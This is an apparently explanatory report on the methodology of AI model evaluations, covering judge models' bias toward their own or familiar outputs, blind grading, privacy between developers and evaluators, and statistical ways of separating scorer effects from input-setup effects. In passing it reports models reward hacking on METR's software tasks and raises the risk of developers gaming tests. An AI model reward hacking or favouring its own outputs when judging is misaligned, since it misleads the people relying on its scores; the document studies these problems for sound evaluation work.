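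Excluding a provider's own judge doesn't make the remaining judges accurate. Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the answers without seeing the models' names or the judges' verdicts. One approved 52% and the other 70%, while the four judges approved between 66% and 84% of the same answers. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the answers that all four judges approved. Only calibration against human graders could reveal that the judges were all too lenient.

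### Why hiding the name may not be enough

With one model per provider, Afrasyab could not tell whether a judge was favouring its provider, its own answers or a familiar style. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested the effect of the name directly. Eight models from four providers answered 620 questions that doctors had asked, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. The researchers defined a judge's bias towards its own answer as

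$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

where $J$ is the number of judges and $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gave to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, with 1 as the best. If the other seven judges place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, $D$ is 2. Because everyone ranks the same answer, a model gets no credit for bias simply by writing well.

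With names hidden, all eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with every answer labelled by model. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding the names had not reduced it. The measure can't show which judges were right, though, because the doctors' review was not yet complete.

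A more likely cause is that models prefer text they find familiar. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families judge pairs of answers, and no judge saw its own answers. A family's answers still got 6.7 points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. The researchers also measured how predictable each judge found each text. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to words from their own family as to words from another family. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, and some of the effect remained unexplained.

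The bias isn't universal. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, but found no family preference among Llama and Mistral models. A team therefore has to measure the bias of the judges it uses.

Style can also reveal a model's identity. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which AI had written it, without offering a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models but only 35% of those by the other eight companies' models, and it rarely identified the exact model. The clues included Claude's spaces around dashes and GPT's missing commas before "and" in a list.

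A model's answers can remain identifiable after the text is cleaned up. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that picked the right source out of five chat models 97.1% of the time. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they told models to write plain text without formatting, and when another model rephrased or translated the answers. Rephrasing can also remove details that the grader needs. These experiments used ordinary prose, and a transcript that consists mostly of commands may be harder to trace to a model.

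Leaving out judges from the same provider solves only part of the problem at best. Desai and colleagues found that their three strongest detectors attributed nearly all the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, which fits reports that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's outputs. If judges favour familiar text, a Claude judge might favour Kimi K3 too, even though they come from different companies.

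### Eliciting with names, grading without them

Blinding conflicts with elicitation, because a team can't get a model's best performance without knowing which model it is. For example, Anthropic had trouble with tool commands in 2025 when it put an unfamiliar model into a harness made for another model.

A team can resolve most of this conflict by splitting the work into two stages. In the first, people who know the model tune the setup, run the final tasks and freeze the transcripts. In the second, other people or judges grade the transcripts in shuffled order, after someone outside both groups has replaced the names with random codes. Analysts work with the same codes until they have fixed their rules.

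In the invented cyber task, blind graders would only have to decide whether the model stayed on the three permitted machines. The person who prepares the transcripts removes the model's name, the timestamps and the token counts. If one model ran in Codex and another in Claude Code, the layout of the logs would reveal which was which, so that person also converts every log to a common format. The commands, their results and the model's own words have to stay, because graders may need them to judge what it did.

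The organiser can check how well the blinding worked by asking graders to guess which model produced each transcript. With four equally common models, random guesses would be right 25% of the time. If graders are right on 60 out of 100 transcripts, the blinding has largely failed. Low accuracy is reassuring for human graders but less so for judge models, which may favour a familiar style without being able to name its source. When using a judge model, the team still needs to measure its error rate against expert labels, separately for each model's transcripts.

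Blind grading also does not prevent bias in the first stage, elicitation. The people doing the elicitation know which models they are working on and can try harder with some than with others. METR's check with a second team guards against this better than any change to the transcripts.

Some mistakes are harder to spot when graders don't know which model they are grading. A grader may blame the model for a malformed command that the harness caused. Graders can send such cases back through the person who holds the codes, and the team should then apply any repair to every model's transcripts.

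### Protecting private tasks and private models

To keep developers blind to the tasks, the evaluation team has to test their models without showing them the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the difficulty as a conflict between two parties. Let $P_M$ and $P_E$ be what the model's owner and the evaluator each want to keep private, and $R_M$ and $R_E$ what each requires from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when

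$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing$$

so that each side requires something the other wants to hide. The owner wants to protect the model's weights, design and safeguards. The evaluator may need some of these, along with a version without safeguards and proof that it is testing the same version that users will get. The evaluator wants to protect its tasks and scoring methods, while the owner wants assurance that the evaluator isn't misusing its access.

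Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised the official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need anything so elaborate, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the model throughout.

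Testing through an API protects the model much better than the tasks. Every prompt passes through the model owner's servers, and in agent tests the owner also sees the task unfold as the harness sends back the result of each command. Some developers offer not to retain the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. Because of this exposure, the makers of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one. In a comparison among several developers, each would expose its tasks to every rival whose API it used. A leak could do wider harm if the tasks contained sensitive information about weapons or cyberattacks.

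With an open-weight model, the evaluator can avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers. For closed models, Bucknall and colleagues consider three approaches:

- A neutral intermediary could see both the model and the tasks and pass on only what each side needs. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and everyone would have to trust the intermediary.
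- Cryptography could prove facts about a test without revealing the data behind them. Existing methods mainly protect the model's owner, and the researchers knew of none that could guarantee an API operator wasn't logging the prompts.
- Secure enclaves, protected areas inside a chip, could run the model and the tasks together without exposing either. An early demonstration handled only simple benchmarks and still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

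Of the three options, only an intermediary could have supported a large agentic test when the paper was written. A cheaper option is to retire any task that has been sent to a closed model and write new ones for the next round. That limits the damage from logging, but good tasks take experts a long time to write, and changing them makes scores harder to compare between rounds.

Secrecy also makes elicitation worse. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather tell evaluators more about the model than tell developers more about the test, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. A developer can supply a general guide to its model and a set of practice tasks without seeing the final tasks.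 Secret tests are also harder for outsiders to check, and the researchers suggest that an accreditation body could inspect evaluators on the public's behalf.

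## Separating the effect of the evaluator from the effect of the input

Suppose two teams test the same model on the same tasks, and team A reports 52% while team B reports 46%. Their input setups differ, and so do their scorers ("scorer" here means the whole evaluator structure). The 6-point gap is therefore the sum of two effects that neither team has measured. The scorers might agree while B's setup gets 6 points less out of the model, or the setups might be equally good while B's scorer is 6 points stricter. The two effects could also partly cancel, in which case each may be much larger than the gap. Running both pipelines a hundred more times would give a more precise estimate of the gap but wouldn't show how much each effect contributes to it.

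Teams that have calibrated their scorers on enough expert labels can correct both scores and attribute the remaining difference to the input. Without labels, teams can still exchange parts of their pipelines to estimate how much of the gap comes from the scorers and how much from the input, but they won't learn from this whose scorer is right.

### Exchanging transcripts and exchanging inputs

In a transcript exchange, team B's scorer grades the transcripts that team A saved, so any change in the score comes from the scorer. In an input exchange, the model runs in team B's input setup and team A's scorer grades the result, so any change from A's original score comes from the input or from chance. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of change re-scoring and the second re-generation in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks.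 They note that re-scoring isolates the altered part exactly, because the model produces nothing new.

Transcript exchanges take little work. AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that one Inspect command applies a different scorer to a saved log and, by default, adds the new scores beside the old ones. If both teams have saved their transcripts, the input exchange needs no new runs either, since A's scorer can grade the transcripts B already has. This fails if B's harness shows the model the verdicts of B's scorer during the run. A scorer that checks the final state of a machine, for example by running hidden tests on finished code, also needs a copy of that state.

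Re-scoring would also have helped determine how much of Singapore's GSM8K error in the 2024 pilot came from the parser and how much from the length limit. Running the repaired parser on the original transcripts would have shown how many points the repair could recover without a longer limit.

For the two invented teams, both exchanges together give four scores, in per cent.

| | A's scorer | B's scorer | Effect of B's scorer |
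|---|---|---|---|
| A's input | 52 | 40 | −12 |
| B's input | 58 | 46 | −12 |
| Effect of B's input | +6 | +6 | |

B's scorer is 12 points stricter than A's, but B's input setup elicits 6 points more from the model. These effects partly cancel, leaving overall scores of 52% for A and 46% for B. B's lower score is therefore due to its stricter scorer, not weaker elicitation.

The exchanges measure the scorer effect more precisely than the input effect. Suppose each team made 200 attempts, and on A's transcripts B's scorer turns 26 successes into failures and 2 failures into successes. The scorer effect is 12 points. Its 95% margin of error is only about 5 points because the scorers agree on the other 172 transcripts. Measuring the input effect means comparing two separate sets of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the margin is about 10 points, so an input effect of 6 points could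 be due to chance. Comparing the attempts task by task would narrow that margin somewhat. A team that reported only statistically significant effects might conclude that the scorer matters and the input doesn't, partly because the scorer effect is easier to detect.

### When the effect of one part depends on the other

Now change one number, so that B's scorer gives 55% instead of 46% to the transcripts from B's input setup.

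| | A's scorer | B's scorer | Effect of B's scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's input | 52 | 40 | −12 |
| B's input | 58 | 55 | −3 |
| Effect of B's input | +6 | +15 | |

This could happen if B's parser accepts only one answer format and B's prompt asks the model for that format. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one part depends on the setting of the other. Here the interaction is 9 points, the difference between −12 and −3. A transcript exchange would correctly measure a scorer effect of 12 points if it used only A's transcripts, and 3 points if it used only B's. Teams therefore need to fill all four cells, which is called a crossed design.

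*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) filled in the four cells for a real benchmark and found a very large interaction. In the benchmark, an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. In the original harness, ordinary software did the retrying, cleaning and submitting, which left the model almost nothing to decide. The original scorer graded the form of the submission and the agent's own account of its work, and it gave invented records the same 0.987 as correct ones. The paper's new harness leaves these decisions to the model, and its new scorer compares the submitted records with the true ones. Three of the seven models tested illustrate the result.

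| | Old harness, old scorer | Old harness, new scorer | New harness, old scorer | New harness, new scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

In the old harness, all seven models submitted identical data, so the new scorer changed every score by 0.013 and didn't separate the models. In the new harness, the same change of scorer raised GPT-5's score by 0.232 and cut Llama's by 0.523. Anyone who tried only a transcript exchange on the old harness would have concluded that the scorer hardly matters. These results cover one task with five runs per model, and the old harness is an extreme case because it did nearly all of the task for the models, so the effect sizes won't carry over to other benchmarks.

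### The score as a sum of effects

With more than two teams, or more than one model, it helps to write each result as a sum. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, treat a score as the model's capability plus systematic shifts from phrasing, settings and context, plus random error. Random error averages out over many questions. A systematic shift does not, so a team that never varies its prompt will mistake the prompt's shift for capability. Splitting the shifts into input and scorer gives

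$$Y_{mistr} = \mu + M_m + I_i + S_s + (MI)_{mi} + (MS)_{ms} + (IS)_{is} + T_t + R_{mitr}$$

Here $Y_{mistr}$ is the result of run $r$ by model $m$ on task $t$, in input setup $i$, as graded by scorer $s$. The overall average is $\mu$, and $M$, $I$ and $S$ are how far a particular model, input setup or scorer is above or below it. The bracketed terms are the interactions between these effects. $T$ reflects how easy the task is, and $R$ is the random variation between runs. $R$ has no $s$ in its index because every scorer grades the same transcript. A complete version would add terms for the three-way interaction, for interactions with tasks, and for inconsistent grading by the same scorer.

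The four cells in the first invented table average 49. Scores on A's input average 3 points below that, and scores on B's input 3 points above. Scores from A's scorer average 6 points above it, and scores from B's scorer 6 points below. Team A's own score is therefore 49 − 3 + 6 = 52, and team B's is 49 + 3 − 6 = 46.

The interaction terms that involve the model deserve the most attention in a comparison across developers. The $(MI)$ term is large when a harness suits one model better than another, and the $(MS)$ term is large when a judge is more lenient towards one model, as Mistral Large was in Fiedler's experiment.

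A plain sum of effects can predict scores above 100% or below zero. Statisticians often avoid this by adding effects on the log-odds scale, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, show how statistical models of this type can also split up the variance in evaluation results. The choice of scale affects what counts as an interaction. A prompt that multiplies the odds by 1.5 lifts one model from 50% to 60%, but another only from 90% to 93%. The prompt seems to help the weaker model more when measured in percentage points, but it helps both equally in log-odds.

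### Why more tasks don't remove the effect of a fixed judge or prompt

A variance component is the variance of one of these terms over the settings it could take. If the scorers that teams might reasonably choose differ widely in strictness, then $S$ has a large variance. Generalizability theory, the method for estimating and using these components, comes from educational testing, where the mark on an essay depends on the pupil, the question and the examiner. Researchers have several examiners mark the same pupils' answers to several questions, and estimate how much each source contributes to the variance in marks. They then use those estimates to calculate how precise the marks would be with other numbers of questions and examiners. They also have to say what the marks should generalise to, since a pupil's average from two particular examiners is a different quantity from the average that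 all qualified examiners would give.

For one model's average score, leaving out the interactions, the calculation is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n_I} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{n_S} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{n_T} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{n_I\, n_T\, n_R}$$

where the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variance components and $n_I$, $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of input setups, scorers and tasks. The model makes $n_R$ runs at each task in each setup. Only the last two terms contain $n_T$. Adding tasks therefore does nothing about the error from using a single input setup or a single scorer.

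Suppose input setups have a standard deviation of 4 points and scorers one of 6, so their variances are 16 and 36. Let the task variance be 1,200 and the run variance 1,300, which are plausible for pass-or-fail tasks that a model solves about half the time. With one run per task in each setup, the formula gives:

| Design | Variance from input and scorer | Variance from tasks and runs | Standard deviation of the score |
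|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one setup, one scorer | 52 | 25 | 8.8 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one setup, one scorer | 52 | 2.5 | 7.4 points |
| Unlimited tasks, one setup, one scorer | 52 | 0 | 7.2 points |
| 100 tasks, three setups, three scorers | 17.3 | 16.3 | 5.8 points |

The last design takes 300 runs of the model, and it beats any number of runs with a single setup and scorer.

If a team ignores the fixed terms, adding tasks also makes its confidence intervals less reliable. With 1,000 tasks, the usual 95% interval in this example is the score plus or minus 3 points, although the score's real standard deviation is 7.4 points. If the effects are normally distributed, that interval will contain the average over all setups, scorers and tasks only about a third of the time. The interval for 100 tasks would contain it about 74% of the time.

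Messing (2026) demonstrated this with real verdicts in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. He took 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and had three judges grade each pair with five wordings of the grading prompt. He treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. He then simulated a researcher who uses one judge and one wording, draws a random sample of pairs and calculates an ordinary 95% interval. With 100 pairs, the interval contained the true value about as often as it should. With 2,000 pairs, it did so only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around that one combination's average. Intervals that allowed for the choice of judge and wording contained the true value at least 95% of the time. For large samples they were wider than necessary, because they also allowed for judges and wordings outside the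 15 combinations.

The same problem affects agent tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the published error margins include only the variation between repeat runs of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

In his results from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt, here the judge's instructions, for less than 0.5%. The responses were fixed, so both figures describe parts of the evaluator and can't show whether evaluators matter more than inputs. His analysis also has no term for a judge scoring some models more leniently than others, a limitation he acknowledges, so the figures can't show how far a change of judge would alter a ranking.

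Averaging over several judges need not require more gradings than using one. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) rotate five judges so that each grades an equal share of the outputs. They tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with five gradings per conversation. A single judge's winner differed from the full panel's in 51% of trials, compared with 20% for the rotation. Rotation can't remove a bias that all five judges share.

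### What "matters more" has to specify

The claim that evaluator structure matters more than input setup could be about average scores, rankings or thresholds, and it may be true for only some of these. We can illustrate this by adding a second model to the first invented example.

| | A's input, A's scorer | B's input, A's scorer | A's input, B's scorer | B's input, B's scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
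| Model X | 52 | 58 | 40 | 46 |
| Model Y | 55 | 50 | 43 | 38 |

The scorer affects average scores far more than the input does. Changing the scorer moves both models' scores by 12 points, while switching from A's input to B's raises X's score by 6 points and lowers Y's by 5, an average change of half a point. Only the input affects the ranking, since Y leads with A's input and X leads with B's, whichever scorer the teams use. If a safety policy set a threshold of 50%, the outcome would depend only on the scorer, because both models reach 50% with A's scorer and miss it with B's. At a threshold of 55%, X's result with A's scorer would depend on the input. At 70%, neither choice would affect the outcome.

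Real scorers can also shift scores without changing the models' order much. In *MLIRBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about compilers, a second judge regraded 900 frozen responses from nine models and raised the models' scores by 1.2 to 6.7 points, yet the top three kept their order. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that the safest and least safe of six models kept their places under 12 different judge prompts, while models in the middle often swapped. A scorer's effect on a ranking therefore depends on how close the models' scores are.

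Averages can hide large effects on particular combinations of model and benchmark. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the harness alone explained about 0.5% of the variance in safety results, but it changed one model's score on one benchmark by 47.5 points.

The scores also have to be on the same scale. In the trade-records benchmark, the old scorer gave 0.648 to an empty submission with a tidy log, so half a point from that scorer isn't equivalent to half a point from one that counts correct records. Berriche and colleagues describe a simpler mismatch between two tests of the same skill. One reports an error, where lower is better, and the other reports a percentage, where higher is better. Before comparing the size of the two effects, a team should convert every scorer's output to the same quantity, such as the share of tasks completed.

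Four cells are enough to compare teams A and B with each other, but far too few to support a claim about scorers and input setups in general. In the first invented table, the variance between the two scorers is 72 and the variance between the two setups is 18, a ratio of 4 to 1. With only two scorers and two setups, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from less than 0.01 to more than 2,500, even if run-to-run noise is negligible. If the ratio stayed at 4, a study would need about eleven scorers and eleven input setups to establish that scorers vary more.

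Published data fall well short of that. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, each with only two or three harnesses. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between two harnesses on the ranking of models was 0.15 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58), where 1 is perfect agreement. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks.

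Whether scorers or inputs appear to matter more can depend entirely on which settings are compared. Suppose a third team joins A and B with an input setup that gives the model no tools, and the model scores 22% with A's scorer and 10% with B's. The variance between scorers stays at 72, but the variance between input setups rises from 18 to 372. It was a quarter of the variance between scorers and is now about five times as large, although nothing about the first two teams has changed. Adding a scorer with a broken parser instead would increase the variance between scorers. Berriche and colleagues found failures of both kinds. One model scored 0.3% or 80.0% on the same saved responses, depending on how strictly the scorer matched answers. Another gained 85.9 points, mainly because the researchers stopped cutting it off at the first line break. Comparing such extremes is of little use for measuring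 the effects of choices that competent teams disagree on.

The set of judges has a similar influence. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculated the highest reliability a single judge could reach when rating answers to MT-Bench questions from 0 to 5, given unlimited items. It was 0.60 for a judge drawn from a panel of nine that included a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 when the panel was limited to the six current models.

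Messing found a reversal of this kind on MMLU. Across four wordings of the prompt, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses broke off before they gave one. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share to 70%. He excluded it because he had required every wording to ask for the same answer format. That rule is defensible, but so is the opposite one for someone studying the prompts that teams actually use, mistakes included. The 70% also depends on marking unfinished responses wrong, and dropping them would have given a different figure. Researchers who want to determine which part matters more need to fix such rules, and list the setups and scorers the rules allow, before they see any scores.

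## Whether evaluator structure moves scores more than input setup

Scoring choices change scores more than input choices do on some tests and less on others, so neither always has the larger effect. Of the six sets of results below, only the one on truthfulness, bias, toxicity and refusals comes from a study that changed both scoring and input. Model sizes are in billions of weights (B).

| Tasks | Models | Changes to the scoring | Changes to the input |
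|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and mental-health support | Five, from a 7B open model to commercial ones | Five judges | None |
| METR's software tasks | GPT-5.4 | Rule for counting cheating | None |
| Truthfulness, bias, toxicity and refusals | Three open models, 7B to 9B | Reading answers from text or from probabilities | Prompt, worked examples, sampling |
| Hacking challenges | Two open models | None | Prompt, tools, temperature, token budget |
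| Medical work | Five open models, 26B to 120B | None | Five harnesses |
| Questions about Office documents | Three commercial models | Repeated grading, leaving out one judge | Repeated answers to the same prompt |

Only METR's software tasks and the hacking challenges bear on capabilities that could be dangerous. The other four rows use harmless tasks.

### Replacing the judge

The most striking figure in favour of evaluator structure comes from Zhu and colleagues, who had five models answer the same questions and grade one another's answers. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the default setting of one judge grading one answer to each question, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in every model's score on MT-Bench, where judges grade answers from 1 to 10.

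The percentage refers to the average over all 80 questions. The table shows how it arises for GPT-5.2's answers.

| Source of variance | In a single grade | Divided by | In the benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.634 | 80 | 0.0079 |
| Repeated answers | 0.076 | 80 | 0.0010 |
| Judge | 0.339 | 1 | 0.3390 |
| Everything else | 0.564 | 80 | 0.0071 |

The judge accounts for 21% of the variance in a single grade, and questions vary almost twice as much as judges. Averaging over 80 questions shrinks every part of the variance except the judge's, whose share rises to 96%. Questions also varied more than judges for Qwen and Llama, but judges varied slightly more for Gemini and Claude.

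The researchers kept the input setup the same throughout, so the 94% measures the judges' effect relative to questions and chance. It can't show that judges matter more than prompts or harnesses. Using a single prompt would raise the prompt's share of the variance just as using a single judge raises the judge's. If the researchers had also picked one prompt at random from a set that affected scores exactly as much as the judges did, the prompt and the judge would each have accounted for about 49% of the variance.

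The differences in points are better evidence that judges matter a great deal. Gemini's answers averaged 8.0 when Qwen graded them and 9.9 when Gemini did. Averaged across all five judges, the three best models were within 0.14 points of one another, so changing the judge could easily reorder them. Three different models came first, depending on the judge.

The pattern was different on MindEval, a test of simulated mental-health support sessions graded from 1 to 5. Qwen's average score ranged from 1.7 to 3.4 depending on the judge, yet four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order. Changing the judge could therefore move a model across a fixed threshold without changing the ranking. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, so a team couldn't use a judge's leniency on one test to correct its scores on the other.

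### Changing what counts as a success

METR's rescoring of GPT-5.4 is the clearest evidence of a large scoring effect on a frontier model. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 13 hours when it counted successes from reward hacking and about 6 hours when it did not. Both estimates used the same harness, prompts and budget, so the scoring rule alone changed the result by a factor of about two.

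Input choices can have effects at least as large. AISI's cyber time horizons rose sevenfold when it raised the token budget. The two factors aren't directly comparable because AISI used different tasks and a stricter success rate, but input effects clearly don't become negligible in the strongest models.

The effect of METR's rule also depends on how often a model cheats. Suppose two models each succeed on 40 of 100 tasks, but the first cheated on 2 of those tasks and the second on 15. Disallowing those successes lowers the first model's score by 2 points and the second's by 15. Part of the apparent scoring effect therefore comes from the model, and from any prompt that changes how often it cheats.

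### Changing prompts and scoring together

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, varied both the input setup and the scoring method. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B on five benchmarks: TruthfulQA (truthfulness), BBQ and CrowS-Pairs (social bias), ToxiGen (recognising hate speech) and XSTest (refusing harmless requests). For the input, they used four prompts, three sampling settings, and zero, three or five worked examples. They scored answers either by parsing the model's text or by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. Sampling settings do not affect these probabilities, and CrowS-Pairs works only with probabilities, so only 612 of the 1,080 possible combinations of model, benchmark and setup made sense to run.

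Scoring had its largest effect on Qwen's TruthfulQA result, which changed by 46.8 points when the researchers switched between text-based and probability-based scoring and kept everything else the same. Qwen's scores on that benchmark ranged from 14.0% to 69.3% across all 48 setups, a spread of 55.3 points, so a single scoring choice could move the score almost as far as all the choices combined.

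This supports the claim for one model on one benchmark, but switching to probabilities also changes the input setup. Li and colleagues treat the two methods as measuring different things. A cleaner test would apply two parsers, or two judges, to the same saved text.

To study rankings, they took each pair of models and counted how often the setups disagreed about which was better:

$$\rho = \frac{\min(N_+, N_-)}{|C|}$$

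Here $|C|$ is the number of setups, $N_+$ is the number in which the first model scored higher, and $N_-$ is the number in which the second did. $\rho$ is 0 when no choice of setup reverses the pair's order, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the setups split evenly. The table gives $\rho$ in per cent for the pair with the most disagreement on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Both scoring methods | Text only | Probabilities only |
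|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9 | 36.1 | 0 |
| BBQ | 43.8 | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4 | 36.1 | 41.7 |
| XSTest | 29.2 | 36.1 | 16.7 |

Input choices can reverse rankings without any change in scoring, as the "text only" column shows. On XSTest, they produced all six possible orders of the three models. Adding the second scoring method increased disagreement on TruthfulQA and BBQ but not on ToxiGen or XSTest, so even within this study the claim about rankings holds on only some benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the text column covers 36 setups, many with random sampling, while the probability column covers only 12.

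A smaller part of the grid has the crossed design needed to test the claim. It combines two prompts with the two scoring methods, without worked examples or random sampling. On TruthfulQA, the models ranked as follows, from best to worst.

| | Answers read from text | Answers read from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | Yi, Mistral, Qwen | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |
| Detailed prompt | Qwen, Yi, Mistral | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |

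A team that scored by probabilities would conclude that the prompt has no effect on the ranking, while a team that read answers from text would find that the prompt determines which model comes first. Apart from one tie, these orders held in repeat tests on three samples, each containing 80% of the questions. The effect of the prompt here depends on the scoring method, so neither simply matters more than the other.

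Li and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in scores came from the model and how much from the input, reading answers from text throughout. Prompts, sampling and worked examples together accounted for 22% to 35% of the variance on BBQ, ToxiGen and XSTest, while the choice of model accounted for 2% to 9%. On TruthfulQA, the model accounted for more (25%) than the input (19%). No single input choice dominated on any benchmark. Interactions made up another 41% to 54%, so a team that tested prompts, sampling and examples one at a time would miss much of their effect. The model's shares were small partly because the three models chosen had similar abilities.

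The models in the main grid are far smaller than those that developers test for dangerous capabilities. Li and colleagues reran the four setups in the crossed table on larger versions of two of them. For Qwen, the spread on ToxiGen shrank from 21.7 points at 7B to 3.7 at 32B, but on TruthfulQA it grew from 49.4 to 63.1. Yi followed the same pattern. These choices can therefore still affect larger models' scores, though two model families are too few to predict the effect on a frontier model.

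Mistakes can change scores more than all of these deliberate choices. When Li and colleagues found eight bugs in their own code and reran the whole grid, one score changed by 50.6 points. The most damaging bug was in the input setup, where the software cut off the end of long prompts and sometimes removed the question. A parser bug also contributed. A reader who saw only the final scores could not have told which part was at fault, as with Singapore's first GSM8K score in the 2024 pilot.

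### The same test in three software packages

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen 2.5 7B through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. This test comes closer to comparing independently built pipelines than their main grid does. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0 | 61.7 | 67.7 |
| BBQ | not available | 91.0 | 68.3 |

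TruthfulQA scores differ by up to 21.7 points across the three packages, and BBQ scores differ by 22.7 points between two. Each package drew its own 300 questions, but sampling differences alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 8 points with samples of that size.

On TruthfulQA, all three packages used probabilities, but in different ways. lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, HELM joined each answer to the question and ranked the combinations, and Inspect listed the options and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. The packages also wrapped the questions in different prompts. The score gaps therefore come partly from the input and partly from the scoring, and separating the two would require editing the task code in each package. The gaps neither support nor undermine the claim that evaluator structure moves scores more than input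 setup, but they show that two teams can use the same model, benchmark, number of examples and sampling settings and still get scores more than 20 points apart.

### Changing settings on hacking tasks

The second strand of the 2025 joint exercise of government institutes covered cybersecurity and comes closest of these studies to testing dangerous capabilities. Seah and colleagues report that UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute tested two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 hacking tasks that were much easier for the models. The institutes used the same baseline, with a temperature of 0.7 (higher temperatures make the output more random), ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running shell commands and Python. They then varied one setting at a time.

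Most settings made little difference. A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect from two alternative prompts or from removing a tool. The largest drop with an alternative prompt was Model F's on InterCode, from 56.5% to 50.8%. Doubling the token budget produced almost no extra successes, in contrast to AISI's later results with newer models.

Temperature was the exception. Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39% between the lowest temperature, 0.55, and the highest, 1.15. Model F's score hardly changed, perhaps because its other sampling settings already excluded unlikely words. (The closing summary swaps the two models, but the detailed results attribute the decline to Model E.)

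The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. With the baseline prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on InterCode and 10.5% on Cybench. The tasks are part of neither the input setup nor the evaluator structure, so this gap isn't evidence for or against the claim. But two teams using different tasks could see a much larger difference in scores than their prompts would cause.

Three features of the exercise limit what we can conclude from the small input effects. The institutes tried only two alternative prompts, and the uncertainty was wide enough to hide moderate differences. Removing the Python tool left Python installed on the machine, so the models ran it from the command line, though they used many more tokens. Finally, every institute started from the same harness, so the exercise measured the effect of small adjustments to one setup and provides little evidence of how much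 independently built setups would differ.

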